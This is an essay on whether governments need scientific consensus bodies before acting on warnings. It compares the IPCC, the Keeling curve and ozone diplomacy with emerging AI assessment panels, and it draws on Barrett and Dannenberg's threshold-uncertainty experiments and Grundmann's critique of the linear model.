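# Do Societies Need Scientific Consensus Bodies Before They Act on Warnings? Climate Change and AI Compared

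## How climate science reaches governments, and what is claimed about it

Governments usually learn about large technical dangers from scientists, and since the late twentieth century they have set up standing institutions to collect and weigh what scientists know. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its member governments work with scientists, who write its scientific assessments. These are structured reviews in which many experts state what the published research supports, how firmly, and where it conflicts. A standing institution that produces such assessments for governments is a consensus body, and people who want one for another field usually have the IPCC in mind.

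Artificial intelligence (AI) is such a field. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel).

Whether AI needs bodies like these before governments can deal with its risks depends on whether societies in general need a scientific consensus body before they act on a warning. Warning time is the period between the first credible signs of a danger and the point when it is too late to prevent serious harm. The years spent building a consensus body are unavoidable if societies need one before acting, but some of those years may be lost warning time if they don't.

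### Four meanings of "prerequisite"

People who call scientific consensus a prerequisite for action can mean that it is necessary, so governments will not act without it, or that it is sufficient, so governments will act once scientists agree. They can also mean only that consensus makes action more likely, faster or better aimed, or that governments should wait for it even when they could act sooner.

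The claims that scientific agreement is necessary, sufficient or helpful for government action are claims about causes, so history can help test them. One clear case of governments acting while scientists were still divided refutes strict necessity, and one of broad agreement without action refutes sufficiency. Helpfulness is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the agreement, such as how they would have acted in the 1990s had there been no IPCC. The claim that governments ought to wait for agreement is about what is right. No historical case refutes it alone, since its defenders can always reply that the governments that moved early were reckless or lucky. Judging it requires comparing two mistakes, acting on a false alarm and failing to act on a true one, and asking who bears the consequences of each.

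Writers on AI do not always distinguish the claim that scientific consensus is necessary for action from the claim that it helps. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but adds that it does not guarantee cooperation. The executive summary uses a milder phrase, "an important first step toward collective action", which someone could accept while believing only that consensus helps. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) urges policymakers to value evidence and consensus highly, but concedes in a footnote that governments have set important policies without consulting scientists. The paper therefore holds that consensus improves policy, but not that it is strictly necessary.

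*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for researchers and decision-makers to reach consensus, though this could mean only agreeing on what nobody yet knows. The essay estimates that founding the IPCC took almost ten years and that its first report came out two years later, and it argues that the response to AI probably can't wait that long.

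Bommasani also separates three activities that tend to be lumped together as "consensus": generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming agreement about it. The carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, is a famous example of the first in climate science. The IPCC does the other two.

### How the Keeling curve is measured

In the early twentieth century scientists suspected that burning coal and oil was raising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but their few measurements varied too widely to show it. In the 1950s the chemist Charles David Keeling found that air far from cities gave almost the same value every afternoon, about 310 parts per million (ppm). According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*, he proposed continuous measurement at several remote places, and in March 1958 an instrument on the Mauna Loa volcano recorded 313 ppm on its first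 day. The value rose until May, fell until October, and repeated the pattern the next year, because northern plants take up carbon dioxide in summer and release it in winter. The yearly average was also rising. Keeling published both findings in 1960, and the record he began is now called the Keeling curve.

Keeling's instrument was an infrared gas analyser. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the more of it there is in a tube of air, the less light reaches a detector at the far end. But the detector responds to the total amount of carbon dioxide in the tube, which also changes with temperature and pressure. To correct for this, Keeling compared the air with a reference gas. The analyser periodically switches from outside air to a cylinder of gas whose carbon dioxide content is known, and the operators calculate the outside air's content from the difference between the readings.

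Someone must then establish what is in the cylinder. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes how technicians compared each working cylinder 20 to 30 times in the field with a longer-lasting one, and checked the longer-lasting cylinders against standards at Scripps. Those standards were ultimately calibrated with a manometer, which measures the amount of gas from its pressure, volume and temperature. Keeling also required whoever filled the sample flasks at the South Pole to hold their breath and walk ten steps into the wind first.

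*How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) defines the carbon dioxide level, in parts per million (ppm), as the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air after water vapour is removed. If the air were not dried, humid weather would look like a fall in carbon dioxide. Air with 413 ppm when dry has only 400.6 ppm when water vapour makes up 3% of it, a difference equal to nearly five years of growth at the recent pace.

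The observatory also stands at 3,400 metres amid miles of bare lava, with no plants or soil close enough to disturb the readings. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has kept its own record there since 1974. Air still drifts up from the forests below on warm afternoons, so NOAA flags the hours when this is likely, as well as hours when the readings are unsteady. In 2014, only 3,323 of 8,760 hours passed every test. NOAA keeps the readings from the other hours on file but leaves them out of its averages.

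The instruments and calibration behind the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record have changed since it began in 1958. In the early 1970s Keeling's group discovered that its reference gases, carbon dioxide mixed into pure nitrogen, made the analysers read too low, and raised the whole record by 2.5 to 4 ppm. Earlier conclusions still held because most of them rested on differences between readings, not on the absolute level. NOAA replaced its infrared analyser with a laser instrument in 2019, and when lava cut the road in November 2022, measurements moved to the neighbouring volcano, Maunakea, until July 2023. The record still measures the same quantity, and an unbroken chain of comparisons links each instrument to the one before. The best evidence that this works is the agreement between Scripps and NOAA, which use separate instruments, calibration scales and rules for selecting data. Tans and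 Thoning put the average difference between their monthly values from 1974 to 2019 at 0.07 ppm.

The first full-year average for carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa was 315.98 ppm, in 1959, according to the data file of NOAA (2024). The latest was 427.0 ppm, in 2025, a rise of 35%, according to *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* by Betts, Jones and colleagues, which uses the Scripps measurements. This is close to the World Meteorological Organization's global average for 2025, which was 426.8 ppm according to The Straits Times' *Greenhouse gases hit record highs, further rise expected with El Nino* (2026).

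A government that trusts this record can learn from it how fast carbon dioxide is accumulating, but not how much warming will follow, which regions will suffer or what a remedy would cost. To answer those questions, someone has to read tens of thousands of papers that partly disagree.

### How the IPCC makes a report

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by member governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau (its elected officers) draft an outline. The governments, sitting as the Panel, then decide whether the report should go ahead and settle its scope, schedule and budget. The same three groups list possible authors, and the Bureau chooses from those lists. The Bureau looks for a range of disciplines, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of new and returning authors, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Buck, Al Khourdajie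 and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, count more than 700 selected authors for the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest full one. These authors assess existing research, giving priority to peer-reviewed work.

Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments both comment on the second, which comes with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Governments then send written comments on the final version of that summary. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments. Fewer than 14,000 came in the final government round, though governments could also comment on the second draft.

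IPCC authors attach calibrated terms to their main findings. "High confidence" reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. These terms let authors agree on a sentence without overstating their certainty. Bommasani notes that the IPCC reaches decisions by reasoned agreement, without votes, and that when authors cannot converge, they use these terms to report the uncertainty. An IPCC consensus statement can therefore describe how much remains uncertain.

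The last stage is unusual because government delegates agree to every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers in a plenary session. The scientists are in the room to check that each change still fits the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2024) reserves this line-by-line approval for the summaries. Governments "accept" the chapters, meaning they recognise them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the wording. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to correct grammar, make minor edits or bring it into line with the summary.

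The IPCC holds that approval makes the summary more direct and less ambiguous, while others see a political contest. The book chapter *Politics of approval* reports that governments start to influence a report when they approve its outline, long before anyone debates a sentence. It also reports that delegates often receive the final draft of the summary a day or even an hour before the session opens. Pouget and colleagues report that the IPCC has been accused of making overly optimistic predictions because it seeks political compromise. The procedure gives governments and scientists a text that governments find hard to disown. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates at UN climate negotiations do not usually question a view that their own governments have approved.

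The IPCC thus produces two agreements, one among scientists about the climate and another among governments about the scientists' findings. Someone who says consensus must come before action could mean either. The difference matters in practice because scientists can reach the first agreement through ordinary journals and conferences, while the second requires an institution, delegates and time.

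A full IPCC assessment cycle is usually said to take five to seven years, but Buck and colleagues date the sixth from 2015 to 2023 and expect the seventh to end in 2029 or 2030. The reports are also meant to be "policy-relevant, not prescriptive", so their authors can set out what a given limit on warming would require but do not tell governments to adopt it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) describes this restraint as deliberate. But in 1988, as Bommasani quotes the founding mandate, the UN asked for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including possible elements of a future climate convention.

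### From the first measurement to the attribution statement

The dates below show how long each step took. The right-hand column gives NOAA's annual average for carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa.

| Year | Event | CO2 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Keeling begins measuring at Mauna Loa | 313 (first reading) |
| 1979 | A US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C | 336.84 |
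| 1985 | Scientists at a meeting in Villach, Austria, warn that the next century could bring warming greater than any in human history | 346.35 |
| 1988 | The IPCC begins | 351.69 |
| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first report | 354.45 |
| 1992 | Governments sign the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 356.54 |
| 1995 | The IPCC's second report finds "a discernible human influence on global climate" | 360.97 |

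The IPCC was founded thirty years after Keeling's first carbon dioxide reading, but advisers to the US president were already using his data in 1965 to project future carbon dioxide levels.

As the last two rows show, governments signed the climate convention three years before the IPCC attributed any warming to human activity. In its first report, the IPCC had said that unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. By 1992 scientists had broadly agreed for years that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and had a rough figure for how much, but they had not settled whether human activity was causing the warming already under way. Anyone who cites this sequence for or against the need for consensus therefore has to specify what scientists needed to agree on. They also have to specify what counts as action, since the convention set no binding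 limits on emissions.

### What makes an assessment usable

Agreement among scientists does not ensure that anyone reads their assessment. David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues studied efforts to connect science with decisions, and in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) they proposed three tests of whether an assessment gets used. An assessment is salient if it answers questions its users have, credible if they trust its science, and legitimate if they see the process as fair and respectful of the interests and views of everyone involved.

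The IPCC's procedure seems almost designed to meet each test separately. Governments help to set the outline, which serves salience. The review rounds and calibrated terms serve credibility, and the balanced choice of authors and the line-by-line session serve legitimacy. But Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to strengthen one quality normally weaken the others. When delegates from countries with opposed interests must all consent to a sentence, the process gains legitimacy, but specialists may trust the sentence less. The long cycle also reduces salience, because a question that first concerned ministers in 2024 falls just after one full assessment and five or six years before the end of the next. Governments can commission special reports on narrower subjects in between, but those also need review and approval.

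## The case that agreed science must come before collective action

Governments that negotiate over a shared danger have to agree on how serious it is and who will pay to reduce it. While the facts are in doubt, a government that does not want to pay can deny that there is anything to pay for, as well as dispute its share. People who want agreed science first believe that negotiations over costs will not get far until governments can no longer plausibly deny the danger.

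Pouget and colleagues support their "necessary precondition" claim with the examples of climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. In each field, scientists assessed the evidence and governments cooperated to some degree. The same pattern would appear if governments set up scientific bodies only once they already wanted to cooperate.

Radiation is probably the best of these examples. In 1955 the UN General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. In a United Nations University policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) explain that the committee evaluates exposures and risks but has no power to regulate. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape safety standards. Regulators clearly find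 the committee useful, but one case cannot show whether they would have managed without it.

Biodiversity fits the claim less well, because governments signed the UN Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, but the intergovernmental platform that assesses biodiversity for them dates only from 2012. Pouget and colleagues could fairly answer that scientists and officials can share an understanding long before anyone founds an institution. But then their claim alone is not a reason to build a consensus body. Its defenders also need to explain how agreement among scientists changes what governments do.

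### How experts shape what governments want

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who argued in his *Introduction* to a set of case studies (Haas 1992) that governments facing a technical problem often do not know what their interests are. A foreign ministry can work out for itself what it wants from a border dispute, but it needs expert advice to decide what it wants done about a chemical that may be destroying ozone, because the answer depends on what the chemical does. On Haas's account, states try to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth, so officials look for people who can interpret the problem for them.

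Haas called these people an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. They may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to dealing with the problem through policy.

The process starts when officials are unsure what their choices will lead to and ask experts for advice. The experts tell them either what the national interest is or which features of the problem to consider in working it out. Members of the expert community can advise several governments at once, so those governments' positions begin to converge, and a government that has changed its mind can press others to follow. Some of the experts gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, where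 their view of the problem becomes routine. Haas thought cooperation could then outlast the balance of power that first produced it.

If governments form their interests from expert advice, then reasonably consistent advice is necessary rather than just helpful, because without it they have no stable positions to bargain from.

Haas's contributors also tested the idea more carefully than by listing successes. They compared governments over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. In his own case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) described a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials who gathered information on ozone-damaging chemicals, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. He credited the network with some influence over when the rules came and how strict they were, but this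 does not show that there would have been no rules without it. Haas also accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what experts can achieve. Another contributor, G. John Ikenberry, studied economic planning after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

Haas's work is also hard to use as a justification for a body like the IPCC, because the members of an epistemic community share values and want a policy, whereas IPCC authors must leave the choice of policy to governments. A small network of like-minded scientists with contacts in several ministries would meet Haas's definition even if it never published an official assessment.

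### One voice on ozone

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, made a similar case from experience. The Protocol is the 1987 ozone treaty that restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that the two sides had seemed impossible to reconcile until they had an "accepted common body of data and analysis", which he called "the prerequisite for a political solution".

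The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and according to Benedick it based its position largely on the data and arguments of a few chemical companies. His delegation once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. As long as each side brought its own figures, neither had to accept the other's.

In 1984 NASA and NOAA launched an assessment with two UN bodies, the German research ministry and the European Commission, among others. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. The partners probably mattered as much as the contents, because European negotiators could hardly dismiss the study as American propaganda when the Commission had taken part in it.

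Writers on science policy often use the name "one voice" for the argument that governments will act if scientists address them through a single international assessment. Gibson (2015), introducing an old interview with the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, reports that Watson explained how this view took hold in ozone policy and spoke openly about his efforts to promote it. Mostafa Tolba headed the UN Environment Programme during the ozone treaty negotiations. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate governance*, cites him among the commentators who stress the treaty's significance for other global problems, especially climate change.

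Benedick applied this lesson to climate change. In the 1980s, climate assessments came from a small group of largely self-selected scientists. In the summer of 1987, he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body, because he expected governments to find a larger, more diverse group working under their auspices more credible. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. Benedick later judged that the IPCC had largely justified his confidence in the scientists.

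He was defending his own treaty and proposal, so his claim about what was indispensable calls for some caution. In the same testimony, he described the science behind the treaty as speculative and unproven when governments signed it. By an "accepted common body" of data, he must therefore have meant that the negotiators worked from the same models and measurements and admitted the same gaps in them. That requirement is more modest and more believable than settled science.

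### How a common text changes a negotiation

When negotiators accept one assessment, they have less to dispute. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops, which caused intense public controversy in the 1990s and 2000s. Decades of studies then converged on the finding that approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones, and the global debate has often moved on to ethics, economics and governance. People still disagree about these crops, but they can compromise more easily over a labelling rule or a licence fee than over whether a food is safe to eat.

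Velasco and colleagues argue that AI lacks this kind of foundation. They warn that scientists do not agree on what AI is or what impact it can have, and that policies without a solid basis are "subject to being torn down and rebuilt". Yet they also list existing policies, including the European Union's AI Act and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since governments have already started, the argument is about whether AI policy will last. Scientific agreement offers limited protection here because, as they also note, a shift in the science can quickly make policies outdated.

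Governments can also move their dispute into the assessment. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, a study of records of negotiations between states at the IPCC, finds that states try to influence the panel's statement of the consensus to suit their positions in the climate talks. The main division is between older and newer industrial countries, which suggests that delegates are partly arguing about who will pay. Defenders of the IPCC can reply that it is better to have this argument in a room where scientists check each sentence than to repeat it at every later negotiation. I think this is a good reply, but it means that states do some of their bargaining before they have a common text.

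Line-by-line approval makes a text hard for governments to disown, and Velasco and colleagues credit it with securing the support of all 195 participating governments. They also describe IPCC assessments as the scientific foundation of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Pouget and colleagues also value the drafting process, because the officials who help produce a report bring their understanding and contacts to domestic policy work and other international meetings. However, these officials approve a description of the problem, which their governments can fully accept while doing very little about it.

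A common assessment also gives poorer states evidence they could not produce themselves. To detect ozone loss, scientists needed satellites, research aircraft and instruments that could measure gases in parts per trillion. Most governments had none of these, and many were indifferent. Benedick recalls an Indian diplomat who told him early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Such a government has good reason to distrust figures from the countries that want it to change its behaviour, but less reason to distrust a report its own experts helped to write.

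Even rich governments depend on outside evidence about AI. Pouget and colleagues point out that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current systems can do, and that companies guard much of the crucial data. A shared assessment could therefore help more states than the ozone studies did, if companies cooperate.

But a state can receive evidence without having had any say in what the scientists studied. Velasco and colleagues report that perspectives from the global North dominated early bodies such as the radiation committee, with limited input from developing countries. Pouget and colleagues note that the IPCC's procedure also requires significant investment and expertise from participating states, and the poorest states have the least money and expertise to contribute.

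### A game with a catastrophe in it

These accounts explain how agreed science might help, but most are interpretations of events that happened only once. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related question in a laboratory, where they could change what people knew and keep everything else the same.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student received €11, enough to buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20, which they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

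The chips stand for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and the €15 stands for the harm from crossing a climate tipping point, although the students did not know this. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, which were not binding. With a threshold of 150 chips, if ten students gave 15 each, each would finish with €12.50 on top of the €20. If nobody gave anything, each would lose €4.

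Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game with ten groups in each. When the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight groups reached it, and in each of the other two, one student gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200, nine groups gave so little that they were certain to miss it, and the tenth faced a 93% chance of catastrophe. The average group total fell from 150.9 chips to 77.2.

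Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided catastrophe. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups faced certain catastrophe and the other three faced a risk of 80% to 91%.

Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed a higher group total on average than those who knew the threshold, 166 chips against 152. But 82% of them then gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of the students who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged.

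### Why the width of the range matters

Self-interest explains most of this. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, and that the group's total is already inside that range. One more chip then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*. If catastrophe costs each player *X*, the chip saves its giver *X*/*W* on average. The giver pays a price *c* for it and gets back a small benefit *b*, so it pays to give only if

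*X*/*W* ≥ *c* − *b*, or equivalently *W* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

In the experiment, *X* is €15, *c* is €1 for the costly chips and *b* is €0.05, so the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The cheap chips do not change this, because all ten players' cheap chips total only 100, which never takes a group past the bottom of the range.

When the range is 100 chips wide, a costly chip saves the player who gives it only €0.15, much less than the €0.95 it costs. The same chip saves the ten players €1.50 in total and pays them another €0.50. The group would gain by buying chips all the way to 200, but each player does better by leaving the purchase to someone else, a situation economists call a prisoners' dilemma.

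A known threshold changes the incentives. If the other nine players each give 15 chips towards a target of 150, the tenth saves €4.75 by withholding five costly chips but loses €15 as a result. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that here "nature herself enforces an agreement". The players still have to trust one another, because the formula applies only when the total is within reach of the range. A player who expects the others to give nothing cannot avert catastrophe alone, and does best to give nothing too. Pledges matter because they let the players assure one another that enough of them will contribute.

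In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested the dividing line. They added three narrower threshold ranges, with 100 new students for each, and compared the results with two versions from the earlier experiment. The average threshold was 150 in every version.

| Threshold (chips) | Saving to the giver from one more chip | Average group total | Result for ten groups |
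|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 if it completes the total | 150.9 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 were certain to avoid it; 6 had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 9 were certain to suffer it; 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. The theory was less accurate about how much people would give. It predicts that nobody will contribute anything once the range passes the dividing line, but students in that situation still gave a fair amount, often their ten cheap chips and no more.

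The formula also helps explain the finding on uncertain losses. A loss between €10 and €20 averages €15, so the calculation doesn't change. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the spread of the loss but never its average. If the loss were €30, the dividing line would move to about 31.6 chips, and players could in theory cooperate despite a wider range of possible thresholds. An assessment that convinced governments a danger was twice as bad as they had thought might therefore help them cooperate, even if it contained nothing new about where the danger begins.

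### What the players already agreed on

In the experiments, groups cooperated when they knew where the threshold was and failed when they knew only a range of possible values. This seems to support the view that science must come first, but the failing groups already agreed on the facts. The students had all read the same instructions and knew that the threshold existed, what crossing it would cost and how likely each value was, which is more complete agreement than the IPCC could offer any government. They failed because the range was too wide. The experiments therefore show the benefit of knowing where a danger lies, which requires more than agreeing that it exists.

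A defender of consensus could answer that the experimenters filled the role of a consensus body. Barrett and Dannenberg told everyone the threshold, and everyone believed them. If half the group had thought the threshold was 120 and the other half 180, the students might have failed even though somebody knew the true figure. A trusted institution that announced the true figure, 150, could have prevented that failure. This seems to me the best argument for a consensus body from the experiments, but neither experiment tested it, because no group received conflicting information.

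Climate diplomacy looks more like the failing groups. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments endorsed the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg observe that the pledges that followed made it virtually certain that the world would miss this target. Governments had agreed on a number without knowing where the thresholds lie. One estimate they cite places a critical level for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere passed 350 ppm decades ago. Countries may also have pledged too little because cuts are expensive and voters dislike them. An experiment in which ten anonymous students with equal budgets make one decision cannot show how much each cause contributed.

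Scientists may not be able to narrow such ranges enough. According to Climate Central, Barrett believes uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to almost nothing, which he believes can never happen. The requirement looks slightly less strict after the later experiment, in which groups coped with a range of 10 chips. But Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point may be false, may never appear, or may come too late for governments to do much. The problem could be worse for AI, whose effects Pouget and colleagues consider harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

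Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend using treaties to change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than it gains by letting others bear the cost, it will want to join as long as enough others do. Its government can work this out without knowing where the threshold lies. Somebody still has to persuade the first members that the danger justifies a treaty, and a shared assessment may help even without an exact figure for the threshold.

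## The case that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient

People who expect a shared assessment to move governments usually assume that researchers establish the facts, officials learn them, and officials then act. Critics call this the linear model, and it implies that researchers must agree on the facts before policy can follow.

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann criticizes the model by comparing ozone with climate. Serious research on stratospheric ozone began only in the early 1970s, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide and climate since the nineteenth century, yet in 2018 he judged that efforts to control warming had so far failed. If science drove policy, the field with the longer record should have produced the stronger treaty. Grundmann also doubts that scientists have to speak to governments with one voice. He thinks neither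 belief fits even the ozone case, which the model's defenders cite most.

### What scientists agreed on at each step

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Other researchers had already found CFCs in the air at sea level. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict the damage to ozone, which nobody had observed.

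Congress held its first hearing that December. According to Pielke and Betsill's *Policy for science for policy* (1997), a White House task force reported in mid-1975 that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start writing restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences agreed. Government lawyers then found that no agency had authority over some industrial uses. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and regulators used it to ban CFCs from non-essential spray cans in December 1978. Grundmann dates this ban to 1977 and attributes it to the Clean Air Act, but Pielke and Betsill give the more detailed legislative history. Either way, the government acted on model calculations that scientists still disputed.

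The ban also caused fairly little disruption, because companies already sold pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used butane. Benedick recalls that the market for CFC sprays collapsed before any rule existed because so many Americans had stopped buying them.

Refrigeration and other essential uses were harder. For these, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health or welfare. Congress had thus decided in advance how much evidence would be enough. In October 1980 the EPA acknowledged the danger and proposed an immediate freeze on CFC production. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and his first EPA head had little interest in further rules.

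The case for controls then seemed to weaken in 1982, when a National Academy study suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought. Two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the 1977 test. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a review article, uses the history of ozone research to show that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, especially when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models.

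The EPA could not simply drop its 1980 proposal either. If it had withdrawn the proposal, a court could have required scientific evidence that CFCs would not endanger anyone, and the agency had no such evidence. Here, uncertainty weakened the case for delay, which it usually strengthens. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in November 1984. In the settlement a year later, the agency agreed to do more research, hold workshops and support the international process.

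That process produced the Vienna Convention in 1985, in which governments promised research, monitoring and cooperation but no controls. That May, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% the previous October. Nobody had expected this "ozone hole", and researchers soon had three competing explanations for it.

At about the same time, scientists finished the international assessment that NASA and NOAA had launched in 1984. In *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), Watson, who chaired the assessment, recalls that every model showed chlorine and bromine destroying ozone at a height of about 40 kilometres. The models differed on how much ozone the world would lose, at which latitudes and in which seasons.

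Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFCs by half. According to Benedick (2005), thirty years of measurements had by then shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. That December, the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty and said it was assuming that CFCs had not caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Watson had advised American officials to argue as if the hole did not exist. He feared that the case for the treaty would backfire if governments based it on the hole and the cause turned out to be natural.

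In March 1988, six months after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was declining around the world. Grundmann says the panel agreed on this global decline but not on its causes. Benedick says scientists proved CFCs responsible that same month, but he is referring to the Antarctic hole, so the two accounts are compatible. Within days of the report, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making the chemicals.

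When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists broadly agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone, but they still disputed how large the loss would be, whether it had begun outside Antarctica, and what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

### Grundmann's rival explanation

Grundmann attributes the treaty mainly to the economics of CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, so negotiators had few opponents to win over. Substitutes were becoming available at low cost, and giving up CFCs disrupted little else. By contrast, almost every household and industry produces greenhouse gases.

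American companies also wanted equal rules abroad. They complained that the spray-can ban gave an unfair advantage to European producers, who could still sell CFCs for use in sprays. Grundmann thinks this may explain why US producers began to reconsider their opposition to controls in 1986, while their European rivals still cited scientific uncertainty. If he is right, the early national ban gave American industry a reason to want international controls, which it would not have had if the United States had waited for scientists to agree before banning the sprays.

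His claim about cheap substitutes is less secure. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But companies largely stopped research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and Watson thinks this may have set the work back a decade. He also points out that nobody had finished the toxicity tests, which take years. In an earlier paper, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), Grundmann himself wrote that alternatives reached the market only after producers had to give up CFCs. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, also places the main technical advances after the political decision.

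Negotiators in 1987 therefore knew that substitutes were chemically possible, but not that they would be cheap. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compares the problem to the chicken and the egg because nobody would develop substitutes without regulation, and nobody would regulate without the promise of substitutes.

Grundmann also considers the ozone hole important, as a single startling observation that made a slow, invisible process seem urgent. Watson doubts that the hole changed the American position, since the government had already decided to seek a 50% cut, but he believes it mattered a good deal to the Europeans. He showed them satellite images of a hole the size of Antarctica while telling them that scientists had not yet proved the cause.

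The critics disagree about how much the public mattered. In 2002 Grundmann credited a network of campaigners and outspoken scientists who alarmed people in several countries. Pielke cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, but a poll of Americans can't measure what the campaigners achieved abroad, where their main targets were. American environmentalists won so much attention in Britain that in April 1987 its government asked the US State Department to restrain them.

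### What defenders of consensus can answer

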